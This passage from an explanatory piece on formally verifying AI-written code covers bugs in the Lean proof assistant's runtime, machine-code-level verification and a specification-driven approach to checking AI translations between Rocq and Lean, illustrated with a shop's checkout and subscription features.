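Every proof also relies on software and hardware that it doesn't cover. The lean-zip investigation found a memory fault in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that Lean programs need to run. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) used a different Lean bug to make a nonsensical proof of the theorem appear to have passed. The core that checks proofs was sound, and Lean's developers have fixed the bug. Faults like these are much rarer than ordinary programming mistakes, but a single one can affect many proofs.

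Engineers can reduce how much they have to trust by verifying the machine code that the processor runs. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof of this kind. The proof doesn't depend on the compiler, which could introduce a fault even after the source code had been proved correct.

Theorem wants to keep the amount of human work the same however much code the AI writes. For its *lf-lean*, people specified once what counts as a faithful translation between two proof languages, Rocq and Lean, and software turned this into a separate statement for each item the AI translated. The company reports that this was 350 times as fast as verifying by hand. The same approach could work for the checkout rewrite, with "the new code gives the same result as the old" as the general rule. The subscription feature has no older version to match, so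 someone at the shop would still have to decide what should happen when a customer cancels on the day a payment is due.
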